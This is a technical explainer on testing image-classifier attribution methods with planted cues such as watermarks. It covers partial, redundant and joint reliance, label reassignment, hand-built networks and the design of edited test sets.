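# Partial and redundant reliance on a planted cue alongside genuine features

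## What partial and redundant reliance are, and why they upset the test

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input, such as a photograph, by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to that output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture.

Attribution methods differ in what they compute. The simplest takes the gradient, which is how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each pixel. LIME hides patches of the picture in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with the features as players. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each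 of these is a mathematical property of the model's function, and that using such a property to conclude that a feature was important needs a separate justification.

That justification is hard to give for ordinary photographs, because nobody knows what the model used. A bird classifier may rely on the bird, the branches behind it, or both. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on one type of heat map, gives this as the reason an outline of the bird cannot serve as the correct answer.

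### The planted-cue test

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues applied an attribution method to a classifier that told horses from cars. The resulting heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data. The natural interpretation was that the model had learned to use the watermark and that the method had revealed this.

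A planted-cue test creates this accident on purpose. For example, researchers take a set of photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and stamp a small watermark on every dog photograph and no cat photograph. They train a classifier on these photographs, then run an attribution method on the trained model to see where the scores fall. A common summary is the attribution share, which is the sum of the absolute scores inside the watermark region divided by the sum over the whole picture. If the share is high, the method has found the planted cue and passes.

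All of this assumes that the model relies almost entirely on the watermark. The experimenters control the data, but they do not directly control which of several workable rules the model learns from it. In these photographs both the watermark and the animal predict the label, so a model can fit the training data well by using either one alone or both. This is called underspecification. Zhou and colleagues give a hospital example. If a cancer centre puts a timestamp on its X-rays, a model may use the timestamp, or it may use the medical signs a doctor would, and a heat map should highlight the timestamp only if the model uses it.

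### Five models with the same test accuracy

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five hypothetical classifiers on new photographs. All five were trained on the watermarked photographs of dogs and cats. Half of the new photographs show dogs, so guessing scores 50. Removing the cue means erasing the watermark, and removing the genuine features means replacing the animal with scenery that doesn't reveal which animal was there.

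| Invented model | Both intact | Cue removed | Genuine features removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 98 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| Genuine-only | 98 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| Partial | 98 | 74 | 74 | 50 |
| Redundant | 98 | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| Joint | 98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The test assumes cue-only reliance, in which the model answers "dog" if it finds a watermark and "cat" if it does not. If the watermarks are erased, it calls every animal a cat and is right half the time. In genuine-only reliance, the model ignores the watermark and recognises the animals.

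Under partial reliance, the model uses both the watermark and the animal, and removing either one reduces its accuracy. The 74s could arise if the model detects only the watermark in half of the dog photographs and only the dog in the other half. It would then find nearly all the dogs in the intact photographs. Without the watermarks, it would miss half of the dogs but still classify the cats correctly, so its accuracy would fall by 24 points. Removing the animals and keeping the watermarks would have the same effect.

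Redundant reliance corresponds to a rule such as "answer 'dog' if there is a watermark or a dog." When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues use the same logical function to criticise a popular way of checking heat maps, which involves deleting features one after another and tracking the prediction. When two active inputs are joined by "or", whichever is deleted first looks useless because the prediction stays the same.

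In joint reliance, the model answers "dog" only if it detects both a watermark and a dog, and removing either one reduces its performance to chance.

All five models score 98 on an ordinary test set because it carries the watermark in the same places as the training set. High test accuracy therefore does not show which row a model belongs to. A single removal experiment narrows the possibilities but does not settle the question. Removing the watermark leaves genuine-only and redundant models at 98 and drops cue-only and joint models to 50. Removing the animal leaves cue-only and redundant models at 98 and drops genuine-only and joint models to 50. Telling all five apart takes both experiments, whether one reads the accuracies directly or combines them into an index.

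Researchers sometimes read too much into one of the two. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks on a varying proportion of the zebras. With up to 25% of the zebras marked, accuracy stayed fairly stable whether or not the test photographs carried the mark. Beyond that, the accuracy gap between marked and clean test photographs grew from 3.6 to 50 points. They take the 50-point gap to mean that the model had learned only the watermark. That may well be true, but a model that needed both stripes and a watermark would lose the same 50 points. Testing the model on marked photographs with the zebras removed would have shown which explanation was right.

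Real models seldom match a row of the table exactly. Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs and scored their classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog receives a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat (50% is chance). The classifiers scored 92.3 on test photographs marked in the same proportions, 86.3 on photographs with no watermarks, and 79.0 when the mark was equally common on cats and dogs. They therefore relied on both the watermark and the animals. A mark distributed 80 to 20 can yield an AUROC of at most 80 by itself, so at least 12 of the 92.3 points came from something else in the picture. This is partial reliance, and it arose from an ordinary planted-cue design.

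An average over a test set can also hide different behaviour on different pictures. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and sorted each one by comparing the classifier's answers on the whole picture, on the object against a random background, and on the background alone. The classifier needed the original background to get about 35% of the photographs right. For some of these the background alone was enough, and for others the classifier needed both the background and the object. The scheme has no separate category for redundancy, however. If the classifier gets a photograph right from the object alone, the background counts as irrelevant, even if it would also have been enough by itself.

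### What goes wrong with the verdict

Suppose an attribution method puts 60% of its total score on the watermark. If the model is cue-only, the method has misplaced the other 40%. If the model is genuine-only, it has misplaced the 60%. For the partial model in the table, 60% is close to the right share, because the watermark and the animal are each worth 24 points. For the redundant model, the right share is not obvious. A test that assumes cue-only reliance gives the method the same grade in all four cases.

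The grade can be too low or too high. A method may lose credit for highlighting a dog that the model really did use, and there is good evidence that methods also get credit they don't deserve. Clark and colleagues trained one group of classifiers with the informative watermark, another with a watermark equally common on cats and dogs, and a third with no watermarks. They then ran five attribution methods on watermarked test photographs. In every group, including the one trained without watermarks, the pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in the scores. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) also reports attribution to a planted signal in models that did not rely on it.

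A method that highlights whatever is conspicuous would do well on a planted-cue test with any of the five models. Nobody would notice this flaw unless one of the models was known to ignore the cue. The same doubt applies to the 2019 horse watermark. The model may have used the mark, but the heat map is weaker evidence of that than it seemed.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

An experiment in which the planted cue was the whole background exposed the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested which attribution methods can reveal that a model has learned a misleading pattern in its data. They cut birds and dogs out of existing photographs, pasted every bird onto a sky scene and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small eight-layer image network on these pictures. The same architecture, trained on the ordinary photographs, told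 birds from dogs with 94% accuracy, so it could learn to distinguish the animals themselves.

To confirm that the network relied on the planted backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. It scored 97%, the same as when the animals were on their usual backgrounds. They report no test of the animals without those backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues then defined two versions of the correct answer that the heat maps should match, a plain mask and a weighted mask. Both give all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask also spreads the relevance in the pattern that the background receives when no animal is present. Fifteen attribution methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to the weighted mask, where 1 means identical, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can detect a misleading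 background.

Against the plain mask, thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while the other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Against the weighted mask, those two scored highest. The ranking changed this much even though both masks rest on the same assumption about the model, so the mask used as the answer key needs to be well founded.

Zhou and colleagues challenged the assumption by training a model on the same data. It was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. They argue that this result invalidates the claim that a correct heat map must leave the animal blank.

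The table of invented models shows where the disagreement lies. Adebayo and colleagues had measured accuracy with the cue and the genuine features both intact, then with the genuine features removed, and found it high each time. The cue-only and redundant rows both have that pattern (98 and 98). They differ in accuracy with the cue removed, which Zhou and colleagues measured and which is 50 for the cue-only model and 98 for the redundant one.

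Accuracy on the cue alone shows that the cue is sufficient, but not that the model uses nothing else, because we can't learn from a test set without animals what the model does when an animal is present. The 97% accuracy is sound evidence that the network had learned to tell sky from bamboo, and that may have been enough to create a model with a known defect. But the masks depended on the stronger claim that the animal contributed nothing.

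The objection has limits too. Zhou and colleagues describe their result without giving accuracies. They also trained their own model, and two training runs on the same data can produce different kinds of reliance. They showed that the dataset does not force a model to ignore the animals, so the dataset alone cannot justify the masks. It is still unknown whether the original network was redundant. Their remedy was to change the labels so that no model can be accurate without the cue.

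One more argument supports the masks. A model might use the background whenever it is familiar, and the animal only when the background is unfamiliar. Such a model would have the accuracies of the redundant row, yet on an ordinary picture the background alone would determine the model's answer, and a heat map that left the animal blank would be right. The four accuracies are not enough to rule this out, but tests on pictures in which the background and the animal disagree can do so.

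Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report figures of this kind in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used a similar dataset, Waterbirds, in which water birds and land birds are pasted onto water and land scenes. A model trained on a version where every background matched the bird recognised birds on plain grey with 94% accuracy in its worst group, meaning the type of picture it handled least well. On a test set that also contained mismatched pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. That figure would be close to zero if the model always followed the background over the bird, and close to 94% if the background had no influence. Because it lies in between, the model must have classified some mismatched pictures by the bird and others by the background.

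Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the mirrored task, in which the label is the type of scene, with a separate model that reached 92.7% in its worst group on backgrounds alone. When birds and scenes always match in training, the two tasks give the same pictures equivalent labels, so the two models are in effect two runs of one problem. Together, their results come close to the redundant row, where either the bird or the background is enough on its own. In a further analysis of a Waterbirds model, the raw class score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This result is hard to reconcile with a rule that uses the bird only as a fallback.

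These models had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and so knew a good deal about what birds look like. Redundancy is therefore less surprising in them than in a network trained from scratch. In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also found the other extreme. They trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, both perfectly predictive of the label. When the two halves later disagreed, worst-group accuracy fell to 0%, meaning that in at least one type of mismatch the networks followed the digit every time. So the assumption behind the planted-cue test sometimes holds, or nearly holds, depending on the cue, the competing features and the network's earlier training.

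### The dog-shaped hole

Zhou and colleagues' second objection concerns the shape of the masks. If a mask covers the whole bamboo forest behind a dog and stops exactly at the dog's edge, it leaves a dog-shaped hole, and that outline is enough to identify the animal. A heat map could therefore match the mask perfectly even if the model relies on the dog's contour, which is a genuine feature.

The objection doesn't affect the 97% figure, because those test pictures were complete scenes. It does affect attempts to remove the genuine features by cutting out the animal. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the outline of a removed region can reveal the class by itself. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest how large the effect may be. One of their classifiers identified 55.8% of pictures correctly when they blacked out the object along its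 contour, and 34.0% when they blacked out a rectangle around it, where chance is about 11%. (Their text puts the gap at about 13 points, but their table of results gives nearly 22.) The rectangle also covers extra background, which must account for part of the gap, so 22 points is an upper estimate of the outline's effect.

Covering an object with a rectangle still leaves some information about it, because the rectangle's size gives a rough idea of the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier only on objects against black backgrounds, and it still scored about 23% on pictures whose objects they had covered with rectangles.

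In the watermark example, erasing the cue is easy because the experimenters still have the unstamped photographs. Erasing the animal without a trace is much harder, and the safest substitute is to use scenes that never had an animal in them, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

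## Designing the data: force the model to use the cue, build the use in, or leave it open

Experimenters who plant a cue have three ways to handle uncertainty about what the model will learn. They can change the labels so that no model can be accurate without using the cue. They can skip training and set the network's weights by hand. Or they can train the model without forcing it to use the cue, and influence whether it does by adjusting how reliable and how easy to detect the cue is.

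### Forcing the model to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues weaken the connection between the genuine features and the label before they add the cue, a step they call label reassignment. In a two-class dataset, they keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the cue according to the new label. In the photographs of dogs and cats, every picture labelled "dog" would carry a watermark and no picture labelled "cat" would. If r = 0.8, a fifth of the pictures under each label would show the other animal.

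Only the watermark shows which labels the experimenters flipped, so a model that ignores it does best by recognising the animal and giving the label that most often goes with it, which is right 80% of the time. Such a model's expected accuracy is at most max(r, 1 − r). The bound is 1 − r when r is below 0.5. At r = 0.1, for example, calling every dog a cat is right 90% of the time. A model whose expected accuracy is above this bound must be using the watermark. With more than two classes, the experimenters choose a probability for turning each label into each other label, and the bound is the largest of these probabilities.

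On a finite test set, a model that ignores the cue can still beat the bound by luck, for example because the set happens to contain few flipped labels. Write b for the bound and N for the number of test pictures. The chance that such a model gets n or more of them right is at most

Σ C(N, k) bᵏ (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from n to N,

which is the chance of at least n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. With r = 0.8 and 200 test pictures, 95% accuracy means 190 correct answers, where a model without the cue would expect 160 at best. The chance of 190 or more is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 900 million, so luck is not a credible explanation. An accuracy of 85% would be much weaker evidence. The chance of 170 or more correct answers is about 4%, and experimenters who keep the best of several models will see such a result more often than that. The test pictures must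 also be new to the model, because a large network can memorise flipped labels in its training data.

### How much the bound proves

In this example the model beats the bound by 15 points. The watermark and the animal indicate the same label in 80% of the pictures and different labels in the other 20%. To reach 95% accuracy, the model must follow the watermark in at least three quarters of the pictures where the two disagree. If the experimenters then made the watermark unrelated to the label, accuracy on the same labels would fall to 80% or lower. The watermark therefore contributes at least 15 points. This doesn't limit how much the animal contributes, because either the watermark or the animal could be producing the right answer in the pictures where they agree.

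The table gives the expected accuracy, in percent, of four rules that never misread a watermark or an animal.

| Rule | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the animal | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| "Dog" if there is a watermark or a dog | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| "Dog" if there is a watermark and a dog | 100 | 90 | 75 |

At r = 0.8, the redundant "or" rule fails only on unmarked dogs labeled "cat", and the joint "and" rule fails only on marked cats labeled "dog". Each group makes up a tenth of the pictures, so both rules score 90, above the bound of 80. From a score of 90 we can conclude that the model uses the watermark, but not which of the two rules it follows.

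At r = 1, which is the ordinary planted-cue test, the labels are untouched and the bound is 100%. No accuracy can exceed that bound, so we cannot tell from high accuracy whether the model uses the cue.

At r = 0.5 the original picture has no connection with the label, and only the cue can lift accuracy above chance. Zhou and colleagues used this setting for most of their image experiments. They trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five planted changes: a blur, a dimmed centre, a colour shift, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on test pictures, and for those Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all the attribution to fall on the planted change. This is reasonable, because any influence of the bird on the answer could only lower accuracy. But the bird could still raise or lower the model's score for a class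 without changing the answer, so even perfect accuracy does not prove that the model uses only the planted change. The other 30% of the networks fell short of the required accuracy, so similar tests will probably have to discard some runs.

Another way to force the model to use the cue is to make everything else uninformative from the start. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes six kinds of geometric figure, such as filled circles and empty squares, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes for every class come from the same pool, so only the figure predicts the label.

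A network trained on either design gains nothing from learning the genuine features, so neither can show how an attribution method behaves when the model uses those features as well. Choosing r between 0.5 and 1 keeps the genuine features useful but weakens the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues also ran their test over that range.

### The empty corner is part of the cue

A model that answers "cat" when it finds no watermark is using the empty corner where the watermark would have been, so a heat map that highlights that corner on a cat photograph is correct. If the answer key includes only visible watermarks, this heat map would wrongly get a lower score.

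Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of an edit as the pixels it changes, and the joint effective region as the union of these regions over all the edits in the dataset. In their example, images of one class have a watermark along the top edge and images of the other have one along the bottom edge. A model can identify the second class from the missing watermark at the top, so it can be correct to credit the top edge of an image whose watermark is at the bottom. When the watermark's position varies at random, the region has to include every position where it could have appeared.

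A large region makes the test easier to pass by accident. If the joint region covers 40% of the picture, a heat map that spreads its score evenly gives that region an attribution share of 40%. Keeping the cue small and its position fixed avoids most of this problem.

The accuracy bound also depends on the edit leaving no trace outside the region. If the experimenters save only the stamped pictures a second time in a compressed format, the compression may leave faint signs of the label across the whole picture. The model could then beat the bound without using the watermark. Processing every picture the same way, stamped or not, prevents this.

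### Setting the weights by hand

Label reassignment can show that the model uses information from a region, but not which information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give the example of a network that tells squares from circles. The network may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners, and could be perfectly accurate in each case. They conclude that experimenters must design the network as well as the data.

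Zhang and colleagues support this with a small counterexample, a dataset of two pictures, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A trained network classified both pictures correctly. It still classified both correctly when shown only the edge objects, but got only one right when shown only the central objects, which is chance. They conclude that the network had completely ignored the central objects.

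Two pictures are too few to show that the network "completely ignored" the central objects. The objects may have influenced its scores without moving either picture across the decision boundary. But the example is enough to show that 100% accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network can use every feature its designers intended.

Zhang and colleagues instead use a network whose weights they calculated themselves. It names the colour that covers the most pixels in a picture of coloured patches on a plain background. The first layers detect each target colour, later layers count the pixels of that colour, and the network outputs the colour with the largest count. Each colour detector has three parts, one each for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and each part outputs 1 if its value matches the target. The detector adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with 0, so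 it responds only when all three match. Every pixel of a target colour adds the same amount to that colour's count, so Zhang and colleagues know which pixels matter and that they matter equally.

The same arithmetic can produce any of the five kinds of reliance, with more certainty about which kind is present than any trained network offers. Let w be 1 if a detector finds the watermark and 0 otherwise, and let d be the same for the dog. The unit max(0, w + d − 1) responds only when both are present, which gives joint reliance. The unit 1 − max(0, 1 − w − d) responds when at least one is present, which gives redundant reliance.

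Zhang and colleagues use their network for a one-sided test. Developers usually present attribution methods as working on any network of a given kind, so failure on one network refutes that claim, while success on one is much weaker evidence for it. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference picture to the real one, failed when the reference was pure black but passed when it had the true background colour, a slightly lighter shade.

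They also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They used it to test a common way of ranking attribution methods, in which the tester inserts pixels in order of their scores and tracks the output. The resulting ranking had a correlation with the true one of 0.42 in the well-behaved network and 0.02 in the unpredictable one. Edits that are absent from the training data can thus corrupt the evaluation, which is a reason to include edited pictures in training where the design allows it.

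Hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones, which Zhang and colleagues accept as a limitation. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small standard image network, and some versions have irregular weights. But training produces overlapping and partly useless computations that nobody would write by hand, so a method could fail on a hand-built network and work on trained ones, or the reverse. To address this, they ran the methods on a standard trained network and saw similar behaviour, but they could only inspect example heat maps because no correct answer was available for that network.

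The approach also limits which pictures can be used, because nobody can write down the weights of a detector for real dogs. One compromise would be to train a dog detector on photographs without watermarks, build the watermark detector by hand, and join the two with one of the units above. Researchers would then know how the network combines the two detectors' outputs, but not how the dog detector works internally.

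*XAI-Units* (2025) extends the hand-built approach to a collection of paired datasets and models, and calculates the correct attributions from each model's formula. It calculates them relative to a baseline input, so the correct answer depends on which baseline the tester chooses, even when all the weights are known.

### Leaving reliance open and steering it

A tester may want a network trained on ordinary labels to use both the cue and the genuine features. No bound guarantees this, but in experiments since 2019, several settings have changed how much networks relied on each.

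An early example, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019), used small black-and-white pictures with two cues, each sufficient to identify which of three classes a picture belonged to. The easy cue was a scatter of dots that was evenly spread, concentrated in the centre or concentrated in the corners. The hard cue was a combination of three small symbols in random places. Networks took about 850 passes through the training data to learn from the symbols alone and about 95 to learn from the dots alone. When trained with both cues present, networks with one layer of 100 hidden units showed cue-only reliance, scoring 96% on the dots alone and 33%, which is chance, on the symbols alone.

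Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the training pictures a dot pattern that belonged to another class. Networks trained on these pictures scored 96% when both cues were present and correct, 85% on the symbols alone and 77% on the dots alone. On new pictures with the same proportion of false patterns they scored 87%, although following the dots would yield only about 77%. Making the dots, the easy cue, unreliable forced the networks to use the symbols, the hard one. Label reassignment relies on the same argument but applies it to the opposite feature.

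The result lies between partial and redundant reliance, since removing either cue lowers accuracy but the networks still do well with only one. The balance depended on network size. Networks with 10 hidden units scored higher with dots alone (81%) than with symbols alone (73%), while those with 500 scored higher with symbols alone (86% against 79%). The single-cue scores need some caution because removing a cue also removes clutter, and clutter can lower accuracy. A network trained on symbols alone fell from 100% to 68% when dots appeared around them.

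In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested more cues at once and made all of them perfectly predictive. In their training pictures of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three architectures followed colour most, and two of them followed it almost without exception. The third, a convolutional network, also picked up size, then shape, then orientation. The order was much the same across ten random starting points. When the training data lacked the colour cue, the networks followed size most.

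On photographs of faces, the networks followed ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age, but none of the three cues accounted for their perfect accuracy on matched pictures. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that another cue, which they had not labelled, explains it. A planted-cue dataset made from real photographs can also contain unlabelled cues.

These mixed pictures show which cue a network follows when the cues disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that this differs from how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network that always follows colour over shape may still have learned the shape.

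Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the number of weight settings that produce each kind of rule. Far more settings give a rule based on a simple cue than one based on a complicated cue, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Training can sometimes still find a rare solution, however. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that some functions take up a vanishing share of the possible weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers nevertheless learned one of these functions at practical input lengths.

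### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work had often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the dog and cat photographs, putting the watermark on only some of the cats lowers its predictivity, and making it smaller or fainter lowers its availability.

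Hermann and colleagues varied how predictive a feature was independently of how available it was. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features and multiplied one feature by a larger factor to make it more available. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. Because a good model should give some weight to both features, the researchers compared the networks' reliance with that of the statistically optimal classifier. The bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks and small in purely linear ones.

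The same result appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network over-relied on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. In pictures from the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery and taking out the scenery's colour each weakened the background and made the networks better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. Size and colour are therefore practical controls for someone designing a planted cue.

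Their theory describes how the two properties trade off in a very wide two-layer network with a common type of nonlinear unit. The feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes that the data vary little around the class averages, which is not true at these predictivities, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact ratio.

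Later experiments show that the same data can lead to different reliance under different training conditions. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built inputs from strings of bits. Each feature is whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, and the network has to discover which positions count. Longer strings make the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive. Transformers lost less accuracy than simple fully connected networks when features became less predictive, but more when features became less available. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also found transformers more robust to noise than an older type of sequence network on a few functions of this kind. Paren's two types of network differed in size and training settings as well as architecture, so architecture may not fully explain the difference between them. Whatever the cause,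 a cue calibrated on one model may behave differently in another.

The amount of data mattered too. With two features and at least 80,000 training examples, both of Paren's architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every setting. In another dataset, five weak features were right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, neither architecture reliably learned the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long, unless the weak features were only two bits long. But when the number of training steps was fixed, transformers learned long features more slowly from larger datasets, and some failed to learn them at all.

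Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, followed networks through training on coloured handwritten digits. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later, so stopping early would have produced a different kind of reliance from the same data. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the reliance on colour, and updating the weights on smaller batches reduced it.

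Researchers most often control reliance on the cue by varying the proportion of pictures that carry it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raised this proportion from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, and the networks relied on the cue more as the proportion rose. Reliance does not always grow steadily. Hinns and Martens's zebra classifiers changed little until a quarter of the zebras had watermarks.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) partly explains when this control works. It studies linear networks trained on clustered data, such as digits with and without a small patch in the corner. Under simplifying assumptions, the network gives a cluster's direction a weight of πm / (v + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data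 gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. A cluster's share therefore affects its weight much more when pictures of the same kind vary a lot than when they are nearly identical. Lim and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small nonlinear network, but results from simple artificial pictures may not hold for photographs.

These controls only make a given kind of reliance more or less likely, so experimenters need pilot runs and must measure each finished model's reliance on the cue. A comparison model trained with the cue equally common in both classes is also useful, since the cue can't help it predict the label. It may not ignore the cue, though. Clark and colleagues note that when a translucent watermark covers part of the animal, a model can benefit from processing the watermark in order to discount it.

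### Which design for which reliance

Redundant and joint reliance need their own designs. To obtain redundant reliance, experimenters can give dogs and cats different marks, so that a missing mark no longer means "cat". They then train the model on some pictures with both an animal and its mark, some with only the animal, and some with only the mark on empty scenery. A model that is accurate on all three groups can answer from either feature, and it has already seen pictures with one feature missing during training.

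To make a model rely on the mark and the animal jointly, researchers can put marked dogs and unmarked cats in one class and unmarked dogs and marked cats in the other, with all four groups equal in size. Neither the mark nor the animal alone then predicts the class, so a model needs both to achieve an expected accuracy above 50%.

| Reliance wanted | Design | How secure the result is |
|---|---|---|
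| Cue-only | Assign labels at random (r = 0.5) and stamp the cue by the new label | Close to certain if test accuracy is near 100% |
| Genuine-only | Make the cue equally common in every class | Likely, but the model may process the cue to discount it |
| Partial | Make an easy cue wrong in some pictures and keep the genuine features reliable | Depends on the model, the amount of data and the length of training |
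| Redundant | Leave the cue out of some training pictures and the genuine features out of others | Secure if accuracy is high on both groups |
| Joint | Make the label depend on the combination of cue and genuine features | Secure if accuracy is well above chance |
| Any of these, known exactly | Set the weights by hand | Certain, but only for simple artificial pictures |

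## Testing the trained model by removing, randomizing and contradicting the cue

All of these designs except the hand-set network leave some doubt about what a particular model has learned, so experimenters edit the test pictures and see how the model's accuracy changes.

### The six test sets

Suppose every training photograph of a dog has a small star in one corner, and every training photograph of a cat has a small circle. The experimenters take photographs the model hasn't seen and make six versions of each, which gives them six test sets. Because every set starts from the same photographs, any difference in accuracy between sets must come from the edits.

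1. Both intact: each animal has its usual mark. Accuracy here is the starting point for every comparison, but it can't show which feature the model uses.
2. Cue removed: the animals have no marks. High accuracy shows that the animal is enough for the right answer. It doesn't show that the model ignores the marks when they are there.
3. Genuine features removed: the marks appear on scenery without animals, and the right answer is the animal that the mark stands for. High accuracy shows that the mark is enough, but the model may still use the animals.
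4. Both removed: the same scenery, without marks. Accuracy should be at chance. If it is higher, the scenery or the editing still gives away the label.
5. Cue randomized: each animal gets a star or a circle by coin toss. A fall in accuracy shows that the marks influence the model's answers. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still use the marks when it can't recognise the animal.
6. Conflict: every dog gets a circle and every cat gets a star. If we count the animal as the right answer, accuracy shows how often the animal wins.

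The randomized set is a mixture of the intact and conflict sets. With K equally common classes, each with its own mark, a random mark is right once in K times, so on average

randomized accuracy = (1/K) × intact accuracy + (1 − 1/K) × conflict accuracy.

With two classes, accuracy with a randomized cue lies halfway between accuracy with the cue intact and accuracy with the cue contradicted. Experimenters who have both of those figures learn nothing more from the randomized one, but this relationship helps when a paper reports only the randomized test.

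Using two marks also keeps removal neutral, because a missing mark doesn't point to either class.

*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a model trained on photographs of skin growths in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign growths. A penalty during training discouraged the model from using the patches. The model did well on pictures without patches, but it still misclassified malignant growths when the researchers inserted patches next to them. It had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

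With a single mark, reporting accuracy separately for each class also helps, because the redundant "or" rule and the joint "and" rule both score 50% overall on the conflict set. The "or" rule gets every unmarked dog right and every marked cat wrong, and the "and" rule does the opposite.

Experimenters should decide which edited pictures to discard before they look at the model's answers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) made matched pairs of pictures with and without a cue, and dropped pairs in which the removal failed or visibly damaged the rest of the picture. They also dropped pairs in which removing the cue barely lowered the model's score for its original answer. This second filter suited their aim of following an influential cue through the network. In a test of reliance, it would throw out the pictures in which the model didn't need the cue.

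Their use of scores is worth copying, however, since scores can reveal an influence that accuracy misses.

### Why one kind of edit is not enough

The table gives the expected accuracy, in percent, of four rules for the star and circle photographs. The rules never misidentify a mark or an animal, and they choose at random when they have no information to use.

| Rule | Both intact | Cue removed | Animal removed | Both removed | Cue randomized | Conflict |
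|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Mark if present, otherwise animal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Animal if present, otherwise mark | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal only | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the mark does not lower accuracy under three of the rules, although only one of them ignores it. The other two rely redundantly on the mark and the animal, so removing either or both does not distinguish them. Testing with a mark that contradicts the animal does, because one rule always follows the mark and the other always follows the animal.

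The conflict test shows which feature a model follows when the mark and the animal disagree, but it can't distinguish a model that uses only the mark from one that uses the mark when present and the animal otherwise. Both score 0. Removing the mark distinguishes them, because only the second model can then use the animal instead.

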